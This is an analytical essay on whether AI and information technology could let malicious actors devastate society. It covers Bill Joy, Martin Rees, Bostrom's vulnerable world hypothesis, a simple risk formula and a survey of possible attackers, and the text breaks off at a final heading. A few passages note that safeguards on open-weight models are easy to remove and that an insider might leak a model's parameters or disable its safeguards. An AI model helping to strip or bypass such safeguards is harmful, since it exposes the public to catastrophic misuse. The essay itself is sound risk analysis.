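# Could information technology in the wrong hands destroy human society? The risk of catastrophic misuse

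## What does the claim say, and where did it come from?

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a powerful technology to bring disaster on a whole society or on humanity. Many writers on the future of technology believe that information technology, now especially advanced artificial intelligence (AI), could let a malicious person, group or government do this. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that a country, group or individual could cause a global catastrophe with weapons of mass destruction that AI had helped to create. In other versions of the claim, an attacker cripples the computers on which a country runs, or a small faction takes power using machines in place of soldiers and officials. In nearly all versions, the software would kill only indirectly, by helping someone do something that used to need more people, training or time.

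Misuse here covers both intended harm and harm that someone accepts in order to achieve an aim. It excludes accidents, as well as misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

### Three scales of outcome

Talk of "destroying human society" can refer to outcomes of very different size:

- A mass-casualty disaster kills on the scale of a war or a severe epidemic and leaves most of the world's institutions standing. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland set one published mark when they surveyed 272 AI experts. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they counted an outcome as catastrophic if it brought more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm.
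- Civilizational devastation is a term of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future invention might wreck civilization almost by default. He set two thresholds, either of which is enough: the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade.
- Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. It need not involve many deaths. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify.

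These thresholds differ widely. With a little over eight billion people alive, Bostrom's first threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths, more than a thousand times the threshold in the expert survey. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the people then living. The economic thresholds are just as far apart. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion, whereas the Great Depression, the worst slump of modern times, cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent, for less than ten years.

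A person can consistently think that an attack killing a million people is quite possible and that human extinction by the same means is far-fetched. Arguments about misuse often shift from one scale of harm to another, but evidence for the smallest is, by itself, only weak support for the largest.

### Basic concepts

A malicious actor is anyone who commits misuse, whether an individual, a criminal or terrorist group, a company or a government. A lone attacker and a state differ in almost everything that affects their chances of success.

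Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) relays the standard example from a researcher at Google DeepMind, an AI company, that the information AI uses to help make a vaccine can also help make a weapon. A developer therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous knowledge from a system and keep the rest, because the two are largely the same.

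A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most people use these models as chatbots, which answer one question at a time. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to act in many steps with little human direction. For example, it may search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

Safeguards are measures that hinder harmful use of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and limit who may use the most sensitive functions. Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that fix its behaviour, and the developer then no longer controls how the model is used. The International AI Safety Report 2026,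 a survey of the science by Prunkl, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), also makes this point. According to a summary in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, open-weight models help researchers and poorer organisations in particular, but nobody can recall them after release, their safeguards are easier to remove, and a malicious actor can run them offline. Their misuse is also harder to trace, according to a digest of the report by the sustainable-development institute IISD.

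### What sets information technology apart

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for a technology that could end civilization. The principles behind them have been public for decades, but a bomb requires rare material and an industry to process it, and a second bomb needs as much material as the first. That has so far worked in humanity's favour. Software is different because it can be copied for almost nothing. A frontier model costs a fortune to train, but once it exists, that expense doesn't stop people from misusing a copy, including a stolen one.

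Information technology can also convey skill. Libraries and search engines have long supplied facts, including dangerous ones, but they are poor sources of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. An AI model that answers follow-up questions and suggests why an attempt failed is more like a tutor than a textbook, though how much more is disputed. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, from September 2026, describes specialised knowledge as now accessible to people with little or no training in biology. It also cites a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, whose analysts held that turning such knowledge into a working weapon would still take expertise and the ability to apply instructions in the laboratory.

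Software also increases the speed and scale at which one person can act, because they can run many copies of a program at once, at any hour, without having to recruit and trust accomplices. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues chiefly that AI not only adds a new category of danger but also changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing dangers. On that view, it makes more sense to ask how AI affects epidemics, hacking or coups than how dangerous it is in the abstract.

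Finally, AI may speed up other sciences, some of which produce weapons. 80,000 Hours points to AlphaFold, the Google system for predicting the shapes of proteins that won its creators a Nobel Prize, and to a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The worry is that institutions would not keep up. The bombing of Hiroshima came only twelve years after the first theory of nuclear weapons, while the treaties and norms that have restrained their use took decades to develop. But this part of the argument rests on a forecast, which Amodei offered as a hope for medicine. AlphaFold supports the narrower conclusion that AI can make a breakthrough on a particular problem that researchers had long struggled with.

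None of these properties requires machines smarter than people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* distinguishes three outlooks on AI: that it is a "mirage" of hype, that it is a powerful but manageable "normal technology", and that it is on its way to becoming an "autonomous power". It lists the spread of capability to more actors among the main risks of the second outlook. One can therefore take misuse seriously while doubting every prediction of superhuman AI, although the largest-scale outcomes probably depend on stronger assumptions about what AI will become.

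### Joy's essay and the reply to it

The modern form of the argument dates from April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) and robotics would bring accidents and abuses within the reach of individuals and small groups for the first time, because they would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication would amplify it enormously, because an organism or machine that copies itself goes on spreading after its release, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

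Joy's pessimism drew on the history of the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project physicists began their work because they feared a German bomb, and Joy thought they continued after Germany's defeat largely from momentum. He took hope from the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but others could then easily duplicate them, so a country that perfected them would be doing the work for rogue states and terrorists. Software is similarly hard to develop and easy to copy. Joy wanted scientists to show similar restraint, which he called relinquishment, towards the new technologies.

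The most careful early answer to Joy was *Don't Count Society Out*, by John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001). They granted that the problems were real but criticized what they called tunnel vision, because Joy had extrapolated from the technology and left out the society around it. They recalled that in 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer promised that uranium would soon heat every home and power cars from a reactor the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because of costs, politics, protest and engineering trouble that the forecasters had left out. Genetically modified crops were a more recent example. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought the crops' advance was unstoppable, but within a few years European regulation, Indian protests and consumer boycotts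 had thrown the industry into disarray.

Brown and Duguid argued that if technology and society shape each other, then governments, courts, markets and professional bodies can provide the restraint that Joy could not find. A debate that ignores these institutions, they argued, may leave people feeling helpless when they are not. They thought that relying on individual scientists to refuse dangerous work was a weak remedy by comparison.

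Brown and Duguid's examples fit the misuse problem only in part. Nuclear cars and modified crops needed millions of willing buyers, so the public could stop them by not buying. A boycott can't stop a malicious actor who already has the means to cause harm. But laws, controls on materials, police work and professional norms do constrain such people at least some of the time. Their reply therefore holds up well in arguing that estimates of danger will be too high if they consider only what a technology makes possible. Brown and Duguid also observed that Joy worried less about malicious hands than about technologies getting out of hand, two fears that later writers had to separate.

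They listed natural language processing, the ability of computers to handle ordinary human speech and writing, among the promises of the digital age that never seemed to arrive. It arrived some two decades later. A forecast can fail for twenty years and then come true, so past failures are a poor reason to be confident either way.

### From Rees to the present

Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, made the argument in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. He put the odds that civilization would survive the century at no better than even, a figure based on his personal judgement rather than a model. Much of his case concerned the growing power of small groups and individuals, and he gave equal weight to malice and error. He also bet money that by 2020 one instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would have killed a million people. No known act of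 bioterror has come close to that toll.

In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Forecasting, Prevention, and Mitigation* put AI software at the centre of the danger, which neither Joy nor Rees had done. The 100-page report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors from 14 institutions, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the AI company OpenAI (Cussins, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, 2018). It argued that AI would expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, introduce new threats, and change the typical character of an attack. It predicted large-scale but finely targeted attacks, sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security, and covered only developments plausible within five years (Insurance Journal, *Artificial Intelligence Raises Real Risks from Malicious Hackers, Rogue States*, 2018).

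That restraint made the report more modest than the essays before it. In a statement published by the University of Cambridge, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of a world that could become fraught with "day-to-day hazards". Some of those hazards are now routine. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes criminals who clone the voices of executives and relatives to trick victims into transferring money. This misuse of AI is serious for its victims, but it fits none of the three scales of catastrophe.

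Ó hÉigeartaigh then directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees had helped to found. In June 2026 the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that the centre had published a new study on the subject. According to Anadolu, the researchers consider cybercrime perhaps the most immediate risk. They expect AI to enable a much wider range of people and groups to carry out sophisticated attacks, and they worry that AI agents leave people fewer chances to intervene. They think current models are still limited in biology and chemistry. They call for stricter testing and international coordination, but not for a halt to development. Anadolu doesn't name the study or its authors, and much of its report resembles the concerns of 2018, so it is weak evidence.

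*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, Harvard, 2026) gives firmer evidence that the idea has moved into official thinking. It says that the leading developers, in reports on their own models, and the British and American governments' AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern. It also makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. Concern about a terrorist attack is still far from concern about harm on the scale of Bostrom's 15 per cent.

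### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI models have become much better at working alone. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that they completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. Newer models have gone well beyond that.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used commercial AI models to attack nine Mexican government agencies and compromised some 400 million records, according to research by the security company Check Point reported in The Straits Times. The intruder set the tasks and left the models to work out the steps. However, the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a peer-reviewed study which found that cybercriminals were trying AI tools without gaining much from them. The researchers tell industry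 not to panic yet, and they see a more pressing danger in poorly secured AI agents that legitimate firms adopt. Both findings can be true, since a capable intruder may gain a great deal from tools that are of little help to ordinary fraudsters. The study was due for presentation in June 2026, so its evidence is older than that autumn's models.

The evidence on biology is also mixed. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports his warning alongside test results from the AI Security Institute. The institute found that models had improved at answering questions about biology but still struggled to complete a laboratory design task from start to finish.

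## How could destructive power in many hands endanger everyone?

The general argument about misuse is that if enough people have the means to cause a disaster, somebody will eventually cause one, even if hardly anybody wants to. This argument doesn't depend on tests of current models, which show what particular tools can do at one moment. Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2019, with a thought experiment about a bomb that anyone could build.

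### The urn and the easy bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and one would be enough because people cannot un-invent things. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

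Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

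In that world Szilard can hardly keep the secret, because he can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he won over Einstein and then President Roosevelt, and the government banned nuclear physics, students and professors shut out of their field would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Spies and disgruntled employees would carry the secret abroad, where other scientists would discover it anyway. The government could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and curious people would destroy many cities, and that governments would respond with constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. He calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

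Nothing in the physics of the time guaranteed that nuclear bombs would be difficult to build. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) writes that the energy released by a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. Expert intuition was also a poor guide. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the American armed forces and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, declared, as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off.

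### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilization that has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

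- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to rule out illegal acts by an individual or small group, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, particularly where their vital security interests are at stake.
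- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The hypothesis is conditional, so it could be true of a world that never comes to harm, and it sets no date. A vulnerability can end because affordable protection arrives or because people lose the ability to use the technology. Bostrom deliberately set his threshold for devastation below extinction, because he needed only an outcome bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and government.

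Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he says the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Easy attacks and tempting ones

In Bostrom's scheme, a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability when it is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. If each attack does moderate harm, attacking has to be extremely easy before civilization is in danger, because hundreds of people must each do it, though they need not coordinate. If a single attack does extreme harm, it only has to be moderately easy.

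Bostrom compares two cases that each require five semi-skilled people to work for a year. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous, and Bostrom doubts that this quite amounts to a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same work produces a biological agent that could kill billions after release at a single point. Only one team anywhere has to succeed, and he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. The outcomes differ because the agent spreads by itself, the property that worried Bill Joy.

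Actors who aren't fanatics could also cause a catastrophe. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is the "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to have enough nuclear weapons left after an attack to retaliate, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, either side could have struck first and come through relatively unscathed, or believed that it could. Each would have known that the other was making the same calculation, and fear alone could have started a war between governments that both preferred peace. Bostrom notes that advances in sensing, data processing, AI and drones now threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

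His other two types mostly don't involve misuse. In Type-2b, many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology with a hidden danger accidentally devastates civilization.

### The argument as premises, and the arithmetic

The Type-1 argument has four premises:

1. Technology will give many people, alone or in small groups, the means to take part in devastating civilization.
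2. Some of these people will try.
3. Enough of the attempts will succeed.
4. Policing and protection will not catch up in time.

If all four hold, devastation is the likely outcome. A short formula shows how much each one matters. Let N be the number of people able to act, p the chance that each tries in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance that one person gets through a year without causing a disaster is 1 − ps. If people act independently, the chance that all N of them get through T years is (1 − ps) to the power NT, which for small ps is very close to exp(−NpsT). The risk of at least one success is therefore about

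1 − exp(−NpsT)

where NpsT is the average number of successes to expect over the period. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, published essentially this model. He has no separate s, because the technology in his model never fails once somebody sets it off.

Suppose a million people are able to attempt a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying in any year. Over ten years, that makes one attempt on average. If every attempt succeeds, the risk of catastrophe in that decade is about 63 per cent, because there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody tries. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the risk is about 1 per cent.

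| People able to act (N) | Yearly chance that each tries (p) | Chance of success (s) | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 10% |

These inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but they match one published guess. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment could deter. A million capable people would then include about one such person. If that person acted once in a decade, p would average 1 in 10 million a year.

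A tenfold change in any input has the same effect on the expected number of successes, so people who agree on the formula can still reach opposite conclusions. Sceptics about the spread of destructive power dispute N, those who think hardly anyone wants mass destruction dispute p, and those who stress tacit knowledge, like the RAND analysts, dispute s. Optimists about defence also expect s to fall over time, which would shorten the period T for which the world is exposed.

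### Does destructive power spread?

When Bostrom first released his paper, the economist Robin Hanson replied sceptically in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Hanson noted that many people in technology were warning that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quoted Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons scored about the same per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the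 damage that small actors do.

This is a serious objection to the first premise. If technology had been steadily giving individuals more destructive power, some record of deaths or damage ought to show it. But the objection is weaker against the hypothesis itself than against the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, which Hanson grants that Bostrom's paper doesn't make. A black ball could be a single discovery with no trend leading up to it, much as the destruction of Hiroshima could not have been predicted from records of bombing up to 1944.

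Humanity's survival so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because an easy route to disaster could exist without chance having turned it up. Nielsen argues that random events produce only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands a subject can search where the danger lies. New weapons usually come from that kind of search. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, which smothers fire, and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea absurd, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that consumed everything in its path.

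The example proves only that black balls are conceivable. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even with present levels of policing and governance. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, and thinks much disagreement about existential risk stems from where people place themselves on it. Nobody knows how to measure where on it the truth lies. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn makes invention look more random than it is. Technologies grow out of related ones, so researchers could map the space of possible inventions and spot dangerous ones in advance. Bostrom partly agrees, and suggests picturing balls whose texture gives some clue to their colour. But a map would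 be least reliable for discoveries that depend on science nobody has done yet, as nuclear fission did in 1930.

Even if more destructive weapons are developed, they may not end up in many hands. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, calls it likely that further breakthroughs will make more devastating weapons possible. These would increase the number of people able to destroy civilization only if small groups could get them. Sotos counts only people who can both obtain such a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. He puts today's number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future biological technology, his rough proxy is the nearly 180,000 people who had published repeatedly in a relevant field, though he admits that far fewer do the most relevant work. His forecast that civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries depends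 on this increase, which assumes a weapon that doesn't exist.

Information technology matters to this argument mainly through its effect on N. It would raise N sharply if lack of skill is the only thing preventing a harm, but hardly at all if the harm requires enriched uranium.

### How large is the apocalyptic residual?

The second premise is hard to deny in its weakest form. Bostrom argues that human character is so varied that for almost any imprudent or immoral act, some small fraction of people would choose it. He mentions ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as motives for destroying a city. The size of the fraction is easier to dispute, and he offers no data for his figure of one in a million.

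Ćirković warns that the residual's membership changes and that its size depends on social conditions. He proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalize a significant part of it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is poor evidence for that particular cause, but his general point about social conditions still holds, so p can rise or fall over the period a risk estimate covers.

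The philosopher Émile Torres adds that p depends on what the attacker wants. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) argues that a person deliberately trying to cause extinction would have to be indifferent to their own survival and also want everyone else dead. Few states or political terrorists meet both conditions, because their goals require people to survive. Torres found no notable group that had met both. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off a global or apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Each aim has its own value of p, which is probably smallest for extinction. Bostrom's threshold is easier to reach, since an attacker could cross it without intending to.

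Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would lower Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He assumes that a new black-ball technology is about equally likely to let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could then be anything from one to more than a thousand. Halving the number of potential attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. The number needed could vary by three factors of ten, and a factor of two covers about a tenth of that range on a logarithmic scale.

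That reasoning assumes that, in most cases, there are enough attackers to matter. The formula gives a different result when attempts are rare and one success is enough. In the example with a 1 per cent risk, halving p cuts the risk to half a per cent. Efforts to make people less destructive are therefore worth much more if the residual is tiny than if it numbers in the thousands.

### When actors are not independent

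Attackers copy one another, but the arithmetic treats each person's decision as independent. Bostrom expects that once someone had destroyed a city, the possibility would be on everybody's mind, which would raise p for the rest. Imitation matters most if civilization would fall only after hundreds of attacks. Needing a team makes an attack less likely, because each member has to agree, do the work and keep quiet. If an attack takes five people, N should count possible teams instead of individuals.

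Uncertainty about p creates another kind of dependence. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that p is zero for everyone or 1 in 5 million for everyone. The average is still 1 in 10 million, but if every attempt succeeds, the ten-year risk is 43 per cent rather than 63, because there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody ever tries. Putting a single best guess into the formula can therefore overstate the risk.

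The assumption of independence fails completely for states that face a tempting first strike, because each government becomes more likely to attack as it grows more afraid that the other will. N may be only two, but p can rise for both at once, so the model's reassuring results for small N don't apply to Type-2a.

### Skill and motive

Multiplying N by p also assumes that capable people are about as likely to want a catastrophe as anyone else. They may be less likely, because years of training select for patience and give people careers to lose, and institutions can screen those they employ. If skill and destructive motive rarely go together, the present danger is lower than the formula suggests. But a tool that replaces skill would then do more harm than the number of new users suggests.

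An invented example shows how the risk can grow faster than the number of people with destructive power. Suppose a million trained people each have a 1 in 100 million chance per year of trying to destroy society, and every attempt succeeds. The risk over ten years is about 10 per cent. Now suppose a tool gives the same power to another million people who lack the training, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying per year. The number of capable people doubles, and the ten-year risk rises to 67 per cent.

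Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar argument in remarks quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He accepts evidence that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated, so some people do have both the skill and the motive. But he thinks unskilled and disturbed individuals might gain the most from AI that made mass killing much easier. Unskilled people would presumably fail more often, though, so part of the increase in p would come with a lower s.

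People who want to cause destruction can also acquire the skill to do it. Sotos considers a person who learns a civilization-ending technology in order to use it. That person's chance of trying in a given year is close to 1, so one such person adds more risk than a million harmless experts. The next section examines the record of real attackers to see which of these effects dominates.

### Defence and the length of exposure

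The worked example holds everything constant for ten years. Any constant risk, however small, becomes a near-certainty if it lasts long enough. Much of the case for the hypothesis rests on this assumption of constant risk, which is open to challenge because people respond to danger by building defences. The offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attack or protection cheaper and more effective, can change while the danger lasts.

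Suppose that the yearly risk starts at about 10 per cent, as in the 63 per cent example, and that better protection then lowers the expected number of successful attacks by a tenth every year. The expected total over all future time is one, so the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe is about 63 per cent instead of approaching certainty. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds at the start, the chance over all time is about 1 per cent. Steady improvement in defence can therefore keep the total risk low if it begins before the danger is great. Growth in N, the number of capable people, raises the risk. Sotos calculates that if civilization would last a median of 600 years with N constant, growth in N of 1 per cent a year would shorten that to about 190.

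Nielsen gives several reasons to doubt that defence will keep up. New attacks may arrive one after another, each needing its own remedy, so the world could remain exposed even if researchers answered every one within a year. Besides inventing a remedy, defenders must detect the attack, then test, manufacture and distribute the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the damage has spread. Leaders must decide to act in time, and an attacker might target their ability to decide. Nielsen also argues that markets tend to supply too little safety because it is largely a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it.

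These are good reasons to expect delays, but they don't show that attackers will keep the advantage indefinitely. The fourth premise needs a separate argument for each technology. For instance, a developer who fixes a software flaw can often send the repair to millions of machines, but there is no comparable way to alter an organism that is already spreading.

### Accidents by people who mean well

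If many people held destructive power, carelessness might be more dangerous than malice. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines a world of 10 billion people in which only 500 have a "doomsday button". If each of the 500 has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade, Torres puts the chance of collapse at 99 per cent per decade.

The numbers are right. Five hundred people are 0.000005 per cent of 10 billion, and the chance that none of them slips is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, which leaves a 99.3 per cent chance of disaster. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of error. If each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping per decade, the risk is 39 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 5 per cent. A button is also unusually dangerous because a single slip is enough to cause the disaster. Most dangerous work involves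 many steps, and somebody can notice a mistake at several of them.

Torres concludes that error could be a greater threat than terror, because far more people might cause a disaster by accident than would ever choose to. This is plausible for technologies in which a small mistake has unlimited consequences. The error rate in the button example equals 1 in 1,000 per person per year, which is ten thousand times the rate of deliberate attempts in the worked example above. With other technologies, causing a catastrophe takes sustained effort that nobody would make by mistake.

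The risk of accidents is a further reason to worry about widespread destructive power, but not about malicious actors in particular, because accidents are not misuse. The two can be hard to separate, however. Torres observes that a cult might release its weapon by accident while preparing to use it, and that a state that wanted only regional dominance might misjudge how much force the world could survive.

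### Reasoning from extreme cases

Hanson also worries that building policy around very unlikely but extreme scenarios will produce bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some extreme scenarios favour more government and others favour less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. Bostrom wrote that he would pass over the dangers of stronger policing and world governance largely because they were already well known. Hanson replied that some of these dangers may be as novel and as little appreciated as the technological ones. He also thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites their response to early fears about nanotechnology.

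*Big bang, low bar* (2023) argues that the greater the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. This principle conflicts with the position above less than it appears to, because taking a risk seriously can mean studying it. A small chance of losing a billion lives easily justifies the expense of study, but it doesn't follow that it justifies rebuilding the world's governments. A permanent global tyranny would also be an enormous loss, so the low bar applies to that danger as well.

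## Who would want to do such a thing, and who could?

A weapon cannot cause a catastrophe until somebody decides to use it. Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. One has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, but its people almost never resort to violence. The other has only one such technology, but its people are warmongers. The second world is much more likely to destroy itself, even though counting only weapons would make the first seem more dangerous.

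Few people have had both the wish and the ability to cause a catastrophe. Among private groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo probably came closest. It had money, scientists and a desire to bring about the end of the world, but its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody.

### What each kind of actor would gain and lack

Six kinds of malicious actor differ in what they might gain from devastating a society and in what stands in their way:

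| Actor | Possible gain | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Revenge, fame, obedience to a delusion | Skill, money and helpers |
| Apocalyptic or nihilist groups | The end of a world they think corrupt | Enough skilled members, and time to work unnoticed |
| Political terrorists | Publicity, concessions, territory | Scientific expertise, and a reason to kill their own supporters |
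| Criminals | Money | A reason to wreck the economy they live on |
| Insiders at laboratories and AI companies | Revenge, or a cause pursued with an employer's equipment | Privacy from colleagues, and in most cases any wish to do harm |
| States | Deterrence, conquest, survival of the regime | A way to escape retaliation |

Criminals need victims who can pay, so a collapse of society would ruin them too. They might still cause one if an attack for ransom did more damage than they could control. They also develop methods that others adopt. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian write that terrorists have long borrowed from smugglers and organised crime. They expect AI to help terrorists raise money mainly by making fraud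 more convincing, although most terrorist groups are worse at fraud than professional criminals.

An insider already has the training, equipment and access that outsiders struggle to get. The main example is the letters laced with deadly bacteria that killed five Americans in 2001. The US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them and had acted alone. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the bacteria came from.

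*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), by two American specialists in unconventional weapons, describes insiders mostly as people who help others get in. Technical locks on nuclear weapons probably stop a single employee from launching one, but that employee could give hackers access they would never get from outside. Similarly, if building a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at every mental task) takes an enormous data centre, terrorists can hardly build one, but a radicalised computer scientist who worked there might. A more ordinary danger is an employee who leaks a model's parameters or disables its safeguards.

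States have by far the greatest means to cause a catastrophe. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that very few groups usually have the power to influence something like a nuclear war. Torres therefore wants to combine the study of people who wish for a catastrophe with the researcher Luke Kemp's approach, which asks who would bear most responsibility if one happened. Few governments want a catastrophe. Governments that seek permanent power over everyone else are a separate danger, which does not require mass killing.

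A state might also pass its capabilities to proxies. Byman and Subrahmanian give the example of Iran, which has skilled hackers and close ties to armed groups across the Middle East. But sponsors generally prefer actions they can deny and that will not start a war with a stronger enemy. A group with advanced AI might also develop abilities its sponsor never wanted it to have. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect states to help their proxies with propaganda, hacking and choosing targets, but to stop well short of indiscriminate catastrophe.

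### People who want humanity dead

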